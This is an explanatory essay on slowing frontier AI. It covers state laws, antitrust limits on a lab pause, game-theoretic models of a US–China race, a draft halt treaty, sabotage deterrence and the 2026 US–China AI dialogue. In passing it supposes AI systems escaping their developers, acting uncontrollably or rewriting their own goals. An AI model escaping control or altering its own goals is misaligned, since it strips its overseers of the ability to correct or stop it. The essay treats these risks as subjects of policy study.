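California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the rule that Han and colleagues recommend. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, whereas a team in Han and colleagues' model can't withdraw its pledge mid-race. Illinois went further with an audit law, SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Audits address a weakness in California's approach, since a regulator that relies on a company's own reports may never learn of a violation.

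Neither the proposals made in California in November 2026 nor the federal bills are binding yet. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The permanent ban proposed by Representative Casar and Senator Sanders would go much further. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

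No American or European authority can currently order a developer to slow its research. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would change that in the United States. Without such a law, developers that want a common pace have to agree on it among themselves.

### When competition law forbids the agreement

American law may forbid rival AI developers to agree to a pause. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, usually including agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

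Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient with AI, since most of the people at risk are not customers of these companies. But a company that tested this would face years of litigation and could have to pay its customers three times their losses.

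The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor that decides when all the companies should pause are easier to defend but still risky. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest. The terms that would make a pact credible, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research and set their own timetables. That approach might help them avoid a lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop any of them from racing.

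An exemption would remove this liability, but it would not oblige anyone to slow down. It could let developers write a contract that courts would enforce, which they can't do while the contract is illegal. A statute that required every developer to observe a limit would create that obligation. Felstead notes that it would also largely remove the competition-law problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

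Officials and companies disagree about whether an antitrust exemption is needed. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Yet OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver to let companies talk about safety, and Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for one before acting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former officials, who are mostly sceptical of an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division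 now, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

Much of this disagreement arises because people are talking about different activities. The sceptics have a good case where companies want to warn each other about attacks or compare safety tests. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. But that statement does not cover agreements about output or release dates, and Kanter's remark doesn't show that an agreement on the pace of development would be legally safe.

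Some lawyers think even an agreement to limit the pace of AI development could survive an antitrust challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that he would defend them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. For example, a joint testing programme might need a rule that nobody releases a model before its tests are finished. A general limit on pace would be harder to justify this way.

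Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion in advance, but this often takes months, according to Just Security. A favourable answer from the department states only what it intends at the time, so a later administration could change course. The answer also would not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing.

Congress could offer firmer protection, but a bill published by Senator Adam Schiff's office in July 2026 appears to address a different problem. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) includes an exemption from competition law, but its definitions concern stolen model weights, copied capabilities and tampering. Developers that wanted to agree to develop AI more slowly would probably need a separate exemption.

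Developers would also need to satisfy authorities abroad. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to clean up exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An American exemption would not protect developers from a similar case in Europe. To reduce that risk, they could write the agreement as a minimum safety standard that every company is free to exceed.

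## Agreements between rival states

A law can force an American developer to observe a limit, but no authority can force the United States or China to do so. If one state breaks a promise, the other can break its own in return, leave the agreement, or threaten something worse, such as sanctions or an attack. Carrying out any of these responses also hurts the state that does so, so a government thinking of cheating will ask whether its rival would follow through.

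The threat to resume racing is the easiest to believe, because a state usually wants to race once its rival does. But it deters cheating only if both states care enough about their future dealings.

### A long future cuts both ways

Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that this long future can also delay agreement. States have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and usually several possible deals would leave both better off. The longer a deal will last, the more each state gains by getting the version it prefers, so the longer it will hold out for it.

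Suppose A and B each get a payoff of 1 a year while they race. One possible agreement would give A 4 a year and B 2, and another would give A 2 and B 4. If B accepts A's preferred agreement now, it gets 2 a year. If B holds out for another year, it loses 1 that year, but if A then gives in, B gains an extra 2 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.5, B should hold out only if it thinks A is at least 50 per cent likely to give in that year. At 0.9, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. A makes the same calculation, so two patient states could race for years even though both would honour either agreement once they had signed it.

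A treaty that fixed the gap between American and Chinese AI for decades would give both governments a strong reason to bargain hard over its size. A two-year treaty would weaken that incentive, but the governments would also have less to lose by cheating. One compromise is for the parties to commit permanently to observing limits but renegotiate the levels every two years. A state that did badly in one round could then hope to do better in the next.

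### Two models of a race between states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a careful pace or a faster one that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of a catastrophe.

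A country with a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt. With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 12, and a country's payoffs are:

| | Rival careful, *c* = 5 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 5 | Rival careful, *c* = 20 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 20 |
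|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 70 | 53 | 70 | 38 |
| **Accelerate** | 77 | 65 | 62 | 50 |

When *c* is 20, a country should be careful if it sees at least a 60 per cent chance that its rival will be too, and this threshold falls to 20 per cent when *c* is 60. But both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because the model imposes the full cost as soon as one country accelerates. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore cannot make anyone safer by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might instead grow when a second country accelerates.

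The model also has a version in which the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round and ends the game. Suppose *c* is 5 and, until AGI arrives, the countries earn the payoffs from the earlier repeated game (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for cheating and 1 for racing). A threat to accelerate permanently then preserves restraint if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 44 per cent. If the advantage of being first is ten times as large, the chance must be below about 13 per cent.

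Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic about a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs everyone *C*. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. The danger therefore depends on who wins, and a state can reduce it by pausing even if its rival races.

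For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds. Here, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a higher σ makes a lead less decisive.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses whatever its rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

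Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. A *C* of 8.9 means a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Anyone who takes catastrophe to mean human extinction would probably set *C* higher, and might wonder why states race at all.

Perhaps governments doubt the 15 per cent estimate. If racing gave the same boost in speed but carried only a 1 per cent risk, the thresholds in the top row would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. So the case for a moratorium depends heavily on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is, as well as how bad it would be. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

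The model also treats pausing as slow, safe development of superintelligence, in which one of the two states still wins and waiting doesn't reduce the value of winning. If the delay halved the value of a safe win, the lower threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. A ban lasting decades would therefore be harder to sustain than the paper's results suggest.

When one state is well ahead, the other's fear of a catastrophe matters most. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with the *W* and σ of the top row. For values of *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 67 per cent but also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. The laggard accepts the extra risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If the United States is the leader, persuading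 Americans of the danger will therefore not be enough to make both states pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it is of little use for judging what Chinese leaders think. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

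### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that the United States and China would govern through an executive council, and that other countries would join later.

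The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many operations as the higher limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

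The draft also restricts research, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. After five years of unrestricted research, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computing power at the start. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make compliance easier to check.

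The treaty's proponents concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI. They argue that racing is more dangerous, but this will persuade only an American president who already rates the danger as highly as they do. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers, but think an unregulated race is more likely to lead to tyranny, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

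A state could leave and quickly start a large training run, because the chips would still exist. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues would leave the chips in place and rely on monitoring and on members' willingness to act against violators. The coalition could sanction a small country that broke the rules and, as a last resort, disrupt its project. If the United States or China left, though, the other would have little choice but to race or risk a war. The treaty is therefore self-enforcing only while both prefer the halt to a race.

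MIRI's researchers say the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint halt that other countries ignored might last a couple of years.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rival states without a treaty. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it safer, they suggest that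 states build data centres far from cities and spell out in advance how they would escalate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state has to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, when nobody can be sure that it would. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival gained a decisive lead. Sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of preventing that lead and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 50 units. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the state thinks the project would otherwise have more than a 17 per cent chance of success.

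Now suppose the rival starts moving its chips underground, which will cut sabotage's chance of success to 20 per cent. After the move, the state should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. A state that puts the chance at 30 per cent would attack now but not after the move, so it has a reason to attack before the construction is finished. Critics therefore have a good case when they say that the doctrine invites pre-emption. The rival, expecting this, has a reason to build in secret.

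Mistakes could also set off an attack. If a training run failed because of a software fault, the state that owned it might suspect sabotage and retaliate. The best defence of the doctrine is that states can already sabotage each other, so they should at least agree on what would provoke it. A treaty with a clear limit would define this better than a threat against "dominance", because each side would decide for itself what counts as dominance.

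### How a leading state might bind itself

The threat of attack would be less dangerous if the leading state could convince others that it wouldn't exploit its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The paper considers a narrow promise that, even if the United States gained overwhelming power through AI, it would not threaten another state's survival.

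Such a promise can prevent war without removing all doubt. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give a country overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. Together these make a 10 per cent chance that China loses its independence. If China would attack at 8 per cent or more, a promise that lowered the last figure to 30 per cent would prevent war, because the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent.

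Patell and Guest doubt that sunk costs would work here, because an aggressive state would again have the most to gain from being trusted. They are more hopeful about deposits that the United States would recover only by keeping its promise. But the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, and a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy.

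The United States could instead try to make exploitation impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, so that the models would refuse to help violate it. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. China would also need to know that there was no second, secret model, and a model that only did ordinary science might still invent new weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself help states make binding commitments, but a state would need that help before its rival pulled ahead.

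Any promise would have to cover American companies as well as the government. Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring an adversary is meant to spare the United States a war, though some Americans may object that it is a concession. They say that during the Cold War the country sometimes chose nuclear forces that made war less likely over forces that would help it win one.

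### Promises that outlast a government

A promise of restraint also has to survive changes of government. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme. It gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed most of its installed centrifuges, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. In return, the others lifted sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders during the negotiations that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

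President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing its main limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American negotiators could not give one.

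To Iran, this looks like a change in American intentions. But one of Trump's main complaints was that the limits would expire, leaving a richer Iran free to build up its programme. That is an argument about a shift in power, and reports that Iran was complying didn't address it.

Iran had given up equipment and uranium, mostly in return for US permission to trade, which a president could withdraw with a signature. China would face the same problem if it closed AI projects in return for permission to buy American chips. China would be safer if it insisted on receiving the chips first, but the United States would then want proof that China wasn't using them to race.

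Frequent elections make the problem worse for a long agreement. If each US presidential election has a 40 per cent chance of producing someone who would withdraw, the agreement has a 22 per cent chance of surviving three elections. Senate approval would not solve this, because presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties, including the INF Treaty. Congress can try to stop them. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law, although a president might challenge the restriction in court. China's leaders change less often, but the country has no independent court or legislature that could hold Xi Jinping or his successor to an agreement.

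### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced both a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise match closely, though the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the State Council said "in November 2026".

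Neither statement mentions a limit on AI development, and Trump had ruled one out before the summit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen the following week, when Trump and Xi were due to meet (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier suggested that the two countries might agree on how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China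 hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear. Neither government is known to have published an outcome.

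If the incident channel does start working, it could show a little about each side's motives. A state loses almost nothing by warning a rival about a terrorist group, so even one that planned to cheat would do it. A state that admitted one of its own models had escaped would reveal more about its motives, because it would be exposing a weakness to its rival. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Until they do, each can keep quiet about its own failures without breaking any promise.

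### What each side objects to

American objections to slowing down are mostly about power. Trump told AI companies not to slow down because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. A limit that also bound China would answer this objection if Americans believed China would comply. Amodei's separate warning about secret non-compliance suggests that many would not believe this. Such doubt fits the intentions explanation.

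Americans worry partly about how strong China already is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests consistently put American models ahead, but people suspect that China has some hidden advantage. Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. If she is right, a larger lead won't make Americans willing to slow down, and they should decide how large a lead is enough before they negotiate.

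The Chinese government has not published a detailed reply to the November proposals. In September its foreign ministry described Amodei's warnings about China as fearmongering and objected to his call for continued limits on chip sales (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026)). This fits the power-shift explanation, since Amodei wants to slow AI down while keeping China as far behind as possible. China would be agreeing to restraint while export controls weakened its position. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning has also urged countries not to form closed blocs in AI (UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*), and Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

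Chinese experts gave other reasons at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests, which casts doubt on the American companies' motives. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". Gao seems to think that the benefits of going faster outweigh the danger, so he might reject a limit even if China trusted the United States and expected to keep pace with it.

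But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow down some of the same systems, so negotiators could start with a rule covering only AI that builds its own successors. They would still have to deal with the chip controls, because a Chinese developer with less computing power might see automated research as its best chance of catching up.
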